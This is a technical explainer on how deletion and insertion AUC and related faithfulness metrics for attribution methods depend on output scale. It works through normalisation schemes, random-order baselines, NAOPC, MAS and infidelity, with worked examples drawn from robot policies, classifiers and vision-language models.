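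A raw drop can also show whether a model uses part of its input. If deleting the whole camera image leaves the likelihood of the policy's own action unchanged, the policy probably isn't using the camera for that action, whether the distribution is narrow or broad. But with a broad distribution, a real shift in the action may change the log-likelihood by only a few hundredths of a nat, so the tester should also check the mean action before concluding that there is no effect. Redundancy can also hide an effect. A robot with two cameras may act normally when either image is deleted, so the tester would have to delete both to find that the policy depends on camera input.

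## Do insertion and deletion AUC remove the effect of output scale?

Insertion and deletion AUC depend on the scale of the model's outputs but not on the scale of the attribution scores. For a Gaussian policy, rescaling each curve between its two endpoints removes the effect of the width σ from log-likelihood curves but not from probability curves. The rescaling also discards information about how strongly the policy relies on its input.

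### What changes the area

Both tests use the attribution scores only to sort the parts of the input, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't change the area under the curve. This can fail if the tester sorts by absolute value, as *Tracing the Evidence* does to rank the image and text tokens behind a vision-language model's answer. Adding a constant to every score can then change the order, because a strongly negative score puts a token near the top.

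The AUC does depend on the output's scale and offset. If a second model's tracked output is c times the first model's plus d at every point of the curve, its AUC is c times the first AUC plus d. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) note in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that the area has the same units as the output. For a model that predicts house prices, the area is an amount of money, so converting rupees to dollars changes it even though the explanation stays the same.

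Published values are therefore hard to compare. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a deletion AUC of −0.899 and an insertion AUC of 1.514 for its own method on CIFAR-10. The area under a curve of unscaled probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the paper's curves must plot something else. For RISE on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it reports 0.282 for deletion and 0.849 for insertion, while the original RISE paper reports 0.108 and 0.727. Differences in the images, blur and step size may explain part of the gap.

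### Min-max normalisation

Min-max normalisation rescales a curve so that the full input scores 1 and the fully emptied input scores 0. For a deletion curve h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, the rescaled value after k steps is

rₖ = (hₖ − hₙ) / (h₀ − hₙ)

Replacing every h by ch + d, with c positive, gives

(chₖ + d − chₙ − d) / (ch₀ + d − chₙ − d) = c(hₖ − hₙ) / c(h₀ − hₙ) = rₖ

The shift d cancels within each difference, and the factor c cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

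For a Gaussian policy with its own mean action μ as the reference, let μₖ be the mean after k deletions. If deletion leaves the width alone, the log-likelihood is

hₖ = −(μ − μₖ)² / 2σ² − log(σ√(2π))

The width appears only as a positive factor and a shift, so it drops out:

rₖ = 1 − (μ − μₖ)² / (μ − μₙ)²

Suppose that deleting the cup patch moves the mean by 0.2 and emptying the whole image moves it by 0.4. The normalised score after deleting the cup is 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75, whether σ is 0.1 or 0.5. The raw log-likelihood drop for the cup is 2 nats when σ is 0.1 and 0.08 nats when σ is 0.5.

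If deletion also changes the width, the logarithm no longer cancels and some effect of σ remains. In a policy with several action dimensions, a factor common to all the widths cancels, but a dimension much narrower than the others still dominates the curve.

The width also cancels when the reference is the demonstrator's action. But deletion can make that action more likely, as the previous section showed. If the action is more likely with an empty image than with the full one, the denominator is negative and normalisation turns the curve upside down. This cannot happen when the reference is the policy's own mean and the width is constant, because the full input then gives the highest possible likelihood.

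For a classifier, whether normalisation removes the effect of temperature depends on which quantity the tester plots. In a two-class model, the log-odds equal the preferred class's lead in logits divided by the temperature, so normalising them removes the temperature exactly. For the classifier whose lead falls from 2 to 1, and to 0 on an empty input, the normalised drop in log-odds is 0.5 at every temperature, while the normalised drop in probability ranged from 0.21 to 0.47 depending on the temperature.

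### When the width decides which method wins

Many deletion tests plot probabilities, and in those tests the width of the policy's output distribution can change which attribution method scores better. In the following invented example, two methods rank the four patches of one image for a Gaussian policy with σ = 0.1. The log-likelihoods are relative to the full image.

| Patches deleted | Shift of mean, method A | Log-likelihood, A | Shift of mean, method B | Log-likelihood, B |
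|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | −3 | 0.10 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −3 | 0.42 | −9 |
| 3 | 0.24 | −3 | 0.42 | −9 |
| 4 | 0.45 | −10 | 0.45 | −10 |

Normalising the log-likelihoods gives 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0 for A and 1, 0.95, 0.1, 0.1, 0 for B. The next table compares the areas under these curves with the areas under the probability curves, for the original policy and for one with ten times the variance (σ = 0.32). The probabilities are also relative to the full image.

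| Curve | AUC for A | AUC for B | Better (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised log-likelihood, either width | 0.65 | 0.41 | B |
| Probability, σ = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.28 | A |
| Probability, σ = 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.61 | B |
| Normalised probability, σ = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.28 | A |
| Normalised probability, σ = 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.39 | B |

The mean action shifts by the same amounts in both policies, and the rankings are the same. In the narrow policy, deleting Method A's first patch lowers the log-likelihood by 3 nats, which removes 95% of the probability, so later deletions can remove very little. In the broad policy, the same deletion removes only 26%, so the later steps, where Method B does better, still affect the AUC.

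Normalising the probabilities can't prevent the reversal. For one model and one image, the curves of all methods share the same endpoints, so normalisation subtracts the same number from every area and divides by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. The reversal happens because taking the exponential of the log-likelihood changes the shape of each curve by an amount that depends on σ.

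Averaging a language model's log-likelihood over the tokens of an answer has a similar effect. For a ten-token answer, the mean is a tenth of the total, so its exponential behaves like the probability in the broad policy, even though the model's distribution is no broader.

The ranking can reverse only if the two curves cross. If one curve lies below the other at every step, it stays below after any increasing transformation, such as a logarithm or an exponential. In the example, A's curve is lower after one deletion and B's is lower after two and three. Plotting the curves together therefore shows whether switching between probabilities and log-likelihoods could change the ranking.

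### Why some models allow better scores than others

Even when two curves both run from 1 to 0, their areas may not be comparable across models. *Normalized AOPC* shows this with four models, each with four features that are present (1) or absent (0). Every model outputs 1 when all the features are present and 0 when none are, so min-max normalisation would not change the curves. The score is AOPC, here averaged over all four deletions.

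| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The top two models are linear, so the true contribution of each feature is known. Deleting features in the true order gives total drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in the top model, an average of 0.75. In the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the model that relies mostly on one feature gets a better score.

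The other two models differ in how their features combine. Deleting x₁ alone removes 0.7 in the "and" model but has no effect in the "or" model while x₂ is present. As a result, the worst ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65, better than the best ranking for the "or" model.

Hama and colleagues derive a formula that explains these differences. They work with regression models, whose outputs, like robot actions, are continuous and need not be near zero at either end of the test. Consider an insertion test that restores n parts in a fixed order. Let Δ for a single part be the gain from restoring it alone to the emptied input. For a pair, let Δ be the gain from restoring both, minus the two separate gains. For a larger set, Δ is the gain from restoring the whole set minus the Δ of every smaller non-empty set within it. Then

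AUC = Σᵤ (n + 1 − last(u)) Δᵤ

The sum runs over all sets u of parts, and last(u) is the position in the order at which the last member of u returns. For the empty set, last(u) is 0 and Δ is the score of the emptied input. The AUC here is the sum of the scores at all n + 1 points, which ranks the orders the same way as the trapezoid rule. The weights arise because an interaction contributes to the score at every point from the one at which the last member of its set returns onward.

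In the "or" model, restoring x₁, x₂, or both gains 0.7, so the interaction is −0.7. In the "and" model, restoring either feature alone gains nothing and restoring both gains 0.7, so the interaction is +0.7. For a high insertion AUC, the feature ordering must complete sets with positive interactions early and leave at least one member of each set with a negative interaction until late.

A well-founded attribution method may therefore not get the best AUC. Hama and colleagues give an example with Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every possible order. Three parts add 3, 2 and 1 on their own, and the first two have an interaction of, say, −1.5. The Shapley values split the interaction equally between those two parts, giving 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Restoring the parts in that order gives outputs of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11. Swapping the last two parts gives 0, 3, 4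 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5. The swapped order has the better AUC because it delays the negative interaction by one step.

Hama and colleagues also prove that this conflict disappears when the output is an increasing function of a sum of separate contributions, as in logistic regression. In that case the Shapley order maximises the insertion AUC for both the probability and the log-odds, because restoring the largest contributions first gives the highest possible sum at every step, so no other curve can rise above it. The curves of two imperfect rankings of the same model may still cross, and which ranking has the higher AUC may then change with the scale.

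### Normalising by the attainable range

The remedy in *Normalized AOPC* is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of deletion could achieve for a given model and input, and to rescale the score between them:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The paper's numbered equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, which gives scores from 0 to 1. With the algorithm's version, the true rankings of both linear models score 1. A positive scale factor or a constant shift in the output also cancels, because it changes the attained score and its limits in the same way.

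The exact version tries all N! orders of N parts. The paper uses it only for texts of up to 12 words, and 12 words already have 479 million orders. It could take far fewer model runs, since different orders pass through the same altered texts. Twelve words have only 4,096 subsets, so a tester could run the model once on each and find the exact limits from the stored outputs. But the number of subsets doubles with every extra word, so this soon becomes impractical too.

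For longer texts, the paper uses beam search, which builds an order one deletion at a time and keeps only the B best partial orders at each step. Each limit requires a separate search. The paper estimates that this takes about B × N² model runs, compared with N for an ordinary curve. A text of 100 words with B = 5 needs about 50,000 runs, which took around one minute for BERT on an A100 graphics processor. Texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. A beam of 5 was enough for most datasets, but AG-News, a set of short news articles, needed a beam of 1,000. The paper suggests that this is because some words affect the prediction only when several are missing together, but it does not test this explanation. If the beam is too narrow, the search may miss the true limits, and an attribution method could then score above 1.

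The experiments covered twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa but poor for the BERT.

To see how much this matters for published comparisons, the paper computes Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The paper defines sufficiency as the AOPC from deleting the lowest-ranked words first, so its best possible value is the lowest possible AOPC.

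| Dataset (longer texts) | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods. Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception, although the paper says the pattern holds on every dataset. SNLI and AG-News had only three models each, so swapping one pair of models changes the correlation considerably. Normalisation can't reorder methods on a single input, but it still changed their overall rankings a little, because dividing by a different range for each input changes how much that input counts in the average.

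The paper recommends normalising when comparing models, even ones that differ only in their random training seed. It identifies eleven studies at leading venues that compared unnormalised AOPC across models. It describes normalisation as unnecessary for comparing attribution methods on one model, but notes that its experiments were too few to rule out exceptions.

Differences between models remained after normalisation. The best attribution method on longer Yelp reviews reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT trained on film reviews and 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa. The paper hypothesises that attribution methods may explain RoBERTa less well, perhaps because words interact more in that model.

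### What normalisation discards

Normalising the curves removes the output scale, but it also removes information about how strongly a policy relies on the image. For example, if one policy has log-likelihoods of 0, −4, −3, −5 and −5 over four deletions, and another has 0, −0.004, −0.003, −0.005 and −0.005, both normalise to 1, 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0, with an AUC of 0.275. Yet deleting the whole image makes the first policy's action about 150 times less likely and barely changes the likelihood of the second policy's action.

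If the policy ignores the input completely, the denominator h₀ − hₙ is zero and the normalised score is undefined. A small denominator can be worse because it produces a number that looks valid. For example, a policy's default action on a blank image may happen to be almost the same as its action on the full image. If its log-likelihoods are 0, −6, −6, −2 and −0.01, the normalised curve falls to −599 and the AUC is −349. One such input can dominate an average over hundreds of ordinary ones. Normalisation had the same weakness on the short film reviews in the previous section.

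Hama and colleagues avoid this division because a model may respond strongly to partial changes even when its outputs at the two endpoints are nearly equal. NAOPC would also handle such a policy, because it divides by the range of attainable scores rather than the difference between the endpoint outputs. But that range can also be zero, for example when a robot has two redundant cameras. Deleting either one alone has no effect and deleting both has the full effect, so both deletion orders give the same AOPC. NAOPC is then undefined, even though the policy relies heavily on its cameras.

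Reporting the total drop h₀ − hₙ next to the normalised area solves most of these problems. In the two-policy example, the drops of 5 nats and 0.005 nats show which policy uses its image. The raw drop still depends on σ, so when the policies have different σ, the shift in the mean action is a better measure of how strongly each one relies on its image. A tester can also set a minimum drop in advance and report how many inputs fall below it.

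### Comparing with a random order

Hama and colleagues measure area from a straight line between the curve's endpoints instead of from the horizontal axis. Area above the line counts as positive for insertion, and area below it counts as positive for deletion, so higher is better in both tests. Adding a constant to the output doesn't change the score, but the score is still in the output's units.

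A straight line is what a random order would produce on average if the parts did not interact. Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same line by assuming that contributions accumulate like a random walk with independent steps, and they observe nearly straight curves for three established attribution methods on an example image. With interactions, however, the formula of Hama and colleagues gives a random order an expected insertion score of

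((n + 1) / 2) × Σᵤ ((1 − |u|) / (1 + |u|)) Δᵤ

where |u| is the number of parts in the set and the sum leaves out the empty set. Single parts contribute nothing to this score. Pairs and larger sets with positive interactions pull the random curve below the line, and those with negative interactions push it above. The expected deletion score has the same size and the opposite sign.

This mattered in their experiment with data from electron collisions at CERN, where a neural network predicted the combined mass of two electrons from 16 measurements. They swapped the measurements one at a time for those of another collision, instead of blanking them. The average scores with collisions paired at random were as follows.

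| Order | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (approximates Shapley values) | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Plain gradient | 1.7 | −5.6 |
| Random | 3.8 | −3.8 |

The gradient method has a positive insertion score relative to the straight line, so it appears slightly useful. But it does worse than the random order on both tests. The two random scores cancel, as the formula predicts. When Hama and colleagues paired each collision with a similar one, the random scores were −0.4 and −0.3, so the straight line was close to the true baseline. A tester can't know in advance whether it will be close, so they should measure the random order.

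Subtracting a random order's area from a method's area gives a score where zero means no better than random, and the score stays stable when the total drop is small. However, it still depends on the output scale. If random orders produce straight lines for the two policies with drops of 5 and 0.005 nats, the attribution method beats a random order by 1.125 nats on the first and 0.001125 nats on the second. This preserves the difference in reliance, but a narrower action distribution would also increase the score.

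Dividing the method's average drop by a random order's cancels the scale, as in the two-patch example in the previous section. For the first policy, the average drop is 3.625 nats for the method and 2.5 nats for a random order, which gives a ratio of 1.45. The second policy has the same ratio, so division, like min-max normalisation, removes information about how strongly a policy relies on its input.

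Neither subtraction nor division can change which of two methods scores better on a single input, so they can't prevent the reversal between methods A and B. They also require more compute, because a single random order is noisy and each one takes as many model runs as an attribution method's curve. Hama and colleagues show 20 random orders in their example plots.

### Normalised likelihood curves in 2026

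Papers that test explanations of vision-language models have started to normalise likelihood curves, but in different ways. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) delete the top-ranked 5%, 15% or 30% of the pixels, or restore them to a blank image. They track the mean log-likelihood of the model's own response and rescale it linearly between its values for the blank image and the original. This min-max normalisation cancels any constant factor in the log-likelihood, including the division by the number of tokens.

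The scores are percentages, and some are negative. On OpenPSG, a set of images with annotated relations between objects, restoring the top 5% of pixels chosen by an attribution method called ATTN-LRP gives −11.8, meaning the original response was less likely than with a blank image. This was the lowest of the seven insertion scores at 5%, but the same method had the highest score at 30%, 39.7, so using a single cut-off would have been misleading.

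*Tracing the Evidence* takes the exponential of the mean log-likelihood per token before normalising. This gives a kind of average token probability, but a reversal like the one between methods A and B is still possible. The paper then replaces each value on a deletion curve with the lowest value so far, so that the curve never rises, and adjusts insertion curves in the corresponding way so that they never fall. For the normalised curve 1, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0, this lowers the 0.4 to 0.2 and the AUC from 0.275 to 0.225. The adjustment can only improve a score, and it helps erratic curves most. On MMStar, one of the paper's six benchmarks, the best two methods differ by only 0.032 in deletion AUC when the test alters just the image, so a change of 0.05 could decide which one scores better.

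*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) tracks perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, as up to 90% of the pixels are replaced with a mean value. The paper describes dividing each perplexity by the perplexity on the original image, but its printed formula exponentiates both perplexities again before dividing. Both versions give the original image a score of 1, but neither fixes the score at the other end of the curve, so the effect of output scale remains. With the plain ratio, a drop in average log-likelihood of 3 nats per token gives a score of 20, while a drop of 0.3 nats gives 1.35.

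| Paper | Tracked output | Rescaling | Does a constant factor in the log-likelihood cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Mean log-likelihood of the model's own response | Blank image and original image fixed | Yes |
| *Tracing the Evidence* | Exponential of the mean log-likelihood of the model's own response | Emptied input and full input fixed | No |
| Bousselham and colleagues | Perplexity of the correct answer | Original image fixed | No |

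The *DEX-AR* results show how much the area under the curve can still depend on output scale. When the test removes the most important pixels first, a larger area is better. On ImageNet, the paper's own attribution method scores 18.10 for the model BakLLaVA, 2.71 for PaliGemma, 2.31 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.85 for Florence-2. Bousselham and colleagues say the ranges differ because of the models' base performance, and they advise readers to compare relative improvements within each model.

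The axis runs from 0 to 0.9, so a model whose perplexity never changed would have an area of 0.9. The best score any method achieved on Florence-2 was 0.85, which is below that. On average, then, deleting the pixels ranked most important made the correct answer slightly more likely. Because the test tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own answer, this could mean that those pixels were misleading the model, the ranking was poor, or Florence-2 hardly used the image for this task.

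## When the measures disagree, which is closer to the truth?

Judging which faithfulness measure to trust requires a model whose use of its input is already known. Training a model on artificial data does not guarantee this, because the model may solve the task in an unintended way. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a heat map that also marked the central objects would have misdescribed it, even though the labels depended on those objects.

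### Networks with a built-in answer

Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. In their main set-up, an image shows several coloured patches on a plain background, and the network has to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. The first layers detect colours by checking whether each pixel's red, green and blue values each match a target exactly. They add up the matches, subtract 2 and set negative results to zero, so the output is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the counts serve as the logits. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small conventional image classifier.

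Every patch pixel adds exactly one to the count for its colour and background pixels add nothing, so the correct heat map is known. Zhang and colleagues score each attribution method against this map by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the method's total attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the attribution on relevant pixels divided by the maximum they could receive. They combine the two into an F1 score and rank the methods by it, then compute the Spearman rank correlation between the F1 ranking and the ranking from each faithfulness measure.

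They also built a version that imitates how trained networks behave on unfamiliar input. It has extra channels that respond to any colour outside the designed set and feed into the counting layers through random connections, so filling a pixel with one of those colours changes the output unpredictably.

| Measure | Correlation, unfamiliar colours ignored | Correlation, erratic response to unfamiliar colours |
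|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-n compares the total score of each set of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are replaced. It agrees best with the known answer in both versions, and deletion agrees better than insertion. Insertion loses nearly all agreement in the erratic version, probably because its early steps use images made almost entirely of replacement values.

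These correlations are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues test seven attribution methods, some with several settings, so the rankings are short. With ten entries, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Several insertion curves also overlap in the version that ignores unfamiliar colours, so tiny differences may have decided their order.

The comparison also favours measures that use the size of the attribution scores, because the F1 score does. Suppose one map gives every relevant pixel a score of 1, another gives half of them 1 and the other half 0.1, and both give irrelevant pixels 0. The F1 score is 1 for the first map and 0.71 for the second. If all the relevant pixels have the target colour, deletion and insertion give the two maps the same result, because both maps rank the relevant pixels first and those pixels are interchangeable. Sensitivity-n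 can score the maps differently, so part of its lead may come from using the size of the scores, as the F1 score does.

### When criteria have to conflict

An ordinary model may have no single correct ranking of explanations. Shanklin and colleagues describe every faithfulness measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgments. Insertion AUC, for example, uses a series of partly restored inputs, takes the model's score on each, and averages the scores. Shanklin and colleagues fit eight measures into this scheme and show that it reproduces each one's ranking of explanations.

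They call two measures non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the measures rank two explanations in opposite orders. They use the four-feature model from the first section to prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are non-equivalent. The proof shows only that these measures conflict in some cases.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict only if parts of the input interact. If a model adds up a separate contribution from each part, the two values sum to the total drop from emptying the input. Improving one therefore improves the other, so they must agree on rationales of the same length.

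Infidelity can disagree with both even in such a model. Suppose four parts contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One method scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, in the right order but ten times too large. Another scores them 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, nearly right but with the middle two swapped. If we alter one part at a time, infidelity is 6.08 for the first method and 0.005 for the second, so the second looks far better. Deleting the top two parts gives a comprehensiveness of 0.7 for the first method and 0.6 for the second, so the first looks better on that measure.

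Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because each measure tests a different claim, not because of measurement error. They advise testers to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's form, governing rules and purpose.

Their example is the notice US lenders must send rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, computed by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more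 than correcting either named factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the treatment of interactions open. They are more definite that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to show where the applicant fell short.

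### What the method explains and what the test tracks

A tester also has to distinguish the quantity an attribution method explains from the quantity a deletion test records. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) varied only the explained quantity. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, on OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 factual questions. OLMoE-1B-7B is a language model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks. For each generated token, Nguyen explained the logit, the log-probability or the probability, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens.

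| Quantities explained | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The lowest correlation is surprising because probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. At any single input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so the two gradients rank the tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many inputs along a path, and the rankings can differ because explaining the probability gives more weight to inputs where the probability is high.

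Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the blank and real inputs, a property called completeness. On this model, the sum was off by a median of 121% of that difference with 50 steps along the path between the two inputs, and by 47% with 200. Nguyen attributes most of this error to the model switching experts along the path.

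The 0.47 does not mean that deletion tests based on probability and log-probability would agree that poorly. In a deletion test the ranking is fixed, and the two quantities rise or fall together at every step. Switching between them can reverse a comparison only if the curves cross, as in the Gaussian example in the previous section.

The logit can change differently from the probability and log-probability. Suppose the chosen token has a logit of 5 and the only other token has a logit of 3. Deleting one part of the input raises the other token's logit to 6, which lowers the chosen token's log-probability by 1.19 nats but leaves its logit unchanged, so this part counts as important only if the test tracks log-probability. Deleting another part lowers both logits by 2, which leaves the probability unchanged, so that part counts as important only if the test tracks the logit.

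Nguyen's rule is to record the quantity that the method explained, alter only the parts that could receive a score, and hold everything else fixed. For an explanation of a whole answer, the tester re-scores the original answer instead of generating a new one. If the recorded quantity differs from the explained one, the method may do poorly only because of that mismatch.

### The case for using the size of the scores

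Deletion and insertion AUC discard the size of the attribution scores, and three measures try to use it. Write φᵢ for the score of part i and s for the model's output. Ancona and colleagues introduced sensitivity-n in 2018. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set S of n parts,

Σ φᵢ over the parts in S = s(x) − s(x with S replaced)

In practice, a tester computes the faithfulness correlation from the first section for several set sizes n. When parts interact, there may be no scores that satisfy the condition for every n. In the four-patch image, the drops from deleting single patches add up to 1.1, but deleting all four lowers the output by 0.8, so scores that fit n = 1 can't fit n = 4.

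Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises the difference between the two sides directly. For a random alteration I, subtracted from the input,

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Infidelity depends strongly on output scale. If the tracked output is a Gaussian policy's log-likelihood, narrowing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies every change in that output by 25. When the attribution scores grow by the same factor, infidelity grows by a factor of 625, although the explanation is no worse. The correlation used for sensitivity-n doesn't change.

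The newest of the three is Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), from Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*. It starts from an ordinary insertion or deletion curve, adjusted so that it never changes direction and rescaled to run between 0 and 1. Call the value after k steps Mₖ. For insertion, MAS compares it with Dₖ, the share of the total attribution that the first k parts hold:

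Dₖ = (|φ₁| + … + |φₖ|) / (|φ₁| + … + |φₙ|)

MAS insertion = average of Mₖ − average of |Mₖ − Dₖ|

The deletion version uses 1 − Dₖ and adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, because a lower deletion score is better. Walker and colleagues then clip the penalised curve to the range from 0 to 1. A map scores well if the parts that restore half the output also have about half the attribution.

The next table applies the measures to the invented four-patch image. Sensitivity-n and infidelity use one patch at a time.

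| Scores for A, B, C, D | Insertion AUC | Sensitivity-n correlation | Infidelity | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.575 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 0.575 | 1.00 | 7.90 | 0.65 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.575 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.9, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.575 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

Only infidelity penalises scores that are ten times too large. Infidelity and MAS both penalise adding 0.5 to every score, but the sensitivity-n correlation does not change, because the shift adds the same amount to every set of a given size.

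Walker and colleagues think the main failing of existing measures is that they don't detect when a constant has been added to all the attribution scores. Unlike multiplying by a constant, adding one changes the ratios between scores and gives unimportant pixels scores they shouldn't have. In their experiments on two image classifiers and two datasets, adding a constant never changed the insertion or deletion scores but always changed the MAS score. MAS must pass this test, because its formula contains the ratio that the constant changes. The sensitivity-n correlation would fail it, yet that measure agreed best with the known answer in *AttributionLab*.

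As further evidence, they measured how consistently each metric ranked three attribution methods across 5,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-101 classifier, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Deletion scored 0.378 and its MAS version 0.678. When they replaced deleted pixels with random values instead of black, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.369 for deletion and 0.680 for MAS.

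A consistent measure can still be wrong. One that always preferred the map with the fewest bright pixels would be very consistent without running the model, and Dₖ depends only on the map. In an example from Walker and colleagues that uses a photograph of a warplane, a noisy map has an insertion score of 0.992 and a cleaner one has 0.975. The MAS penalty is 0.183 for the noisy map and 0.067 for the cleaner one, which reverses their order. Walker and colleagues present the new order as correct because the maps otherwise look nearly identical, but the classifier may have used the pixels that look like noise. None of these experiments uses a model whose relevant pixels are known.

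MAS can also penalise a fair explanation. For a policy with two redundant cameras, the insertion curve is 0, 1, 1. A map that gives each camera half the attribution has shares of 0, 0.5, 1, so its penalised curve is 0, 0.5, 1. A map that gives one camera all the attribution has no penalty and keeps the curve 0, 1, 1, so it scores higher. After clipping, the deletion version gives both maps the same score, so MAS ranks the one-sided map higher even though the policy treats the cameras alike.

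### When scores are meant only as an order

Whether any of this counts against deletion and insertion AUC depends on how people use the attribution scores. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a user can read the scores as predictions of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the top few parts. Sensitivity-n and infidelity test the predictions. They suit Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, whose scores should add up to a change in output.

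RISE scores are average class scores, so a pixel that the classifier ignores gets the overall average instead of zero. Every RISE map therefore contains a constant offset. MAS would penalise this offset, but the offset doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, so it doesn't mislead a user who only wants to know which pixels matter most.

A method whose scores should add up can still rank inputs well when they don't. In Nguyen's experiment, the rankings from Integrated Gradients beat random orders on 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion, despite the large errors in the sums of the scores. The size of the error was only weakly correlated with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22). So a tester who only needs a ranking has little reason to reject one because its scores don't add up. But an AUC can't support a claim that a robot's wrist camera accounted for 60%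 of a decision, because it tests only the order of the scores.

### A known invariance that deletion does not reward

Part of the correct attribution is sometimes known even for a trained model. Networks that predict angles or rotations usually output raw numbers, which a fixed decoder turns into the prediction. For example, a network that predicts the time of day can output the sine and cosine of an angle on a 24-hour dial. The decoder uses only the direction of this pair, not its length, so a pixel that affects only the length can't change the predicted time. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, argue that an explanation of the prediction should ignore such pixels.

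The first test of this used artificial images in which one half sets the direction and the other half sets the length. Conventional attribution to the raw outputs placed up to 72% of its total on the half that could not affect the prediction. Attribution that followed the decoder placed at most 0.04% there.

The same correction did not improve deletion scores for a network that predicted the time of day from photographs of plants. Bin Zaqy and Bent used Grad-CAM to explain six quantities on 100 images, then measured how many hours the prediction changed as they deleted pixels, averaged over the deletion curve. A larger change counts as better. The two explanations that accounted for the decoder changed the prediction by 1.64 and 1.66 hours, the least of the six. Explaining the sum of sine and cosine changed it by 2.57 hours, and explaining the cosine alone changed it by 2.95.

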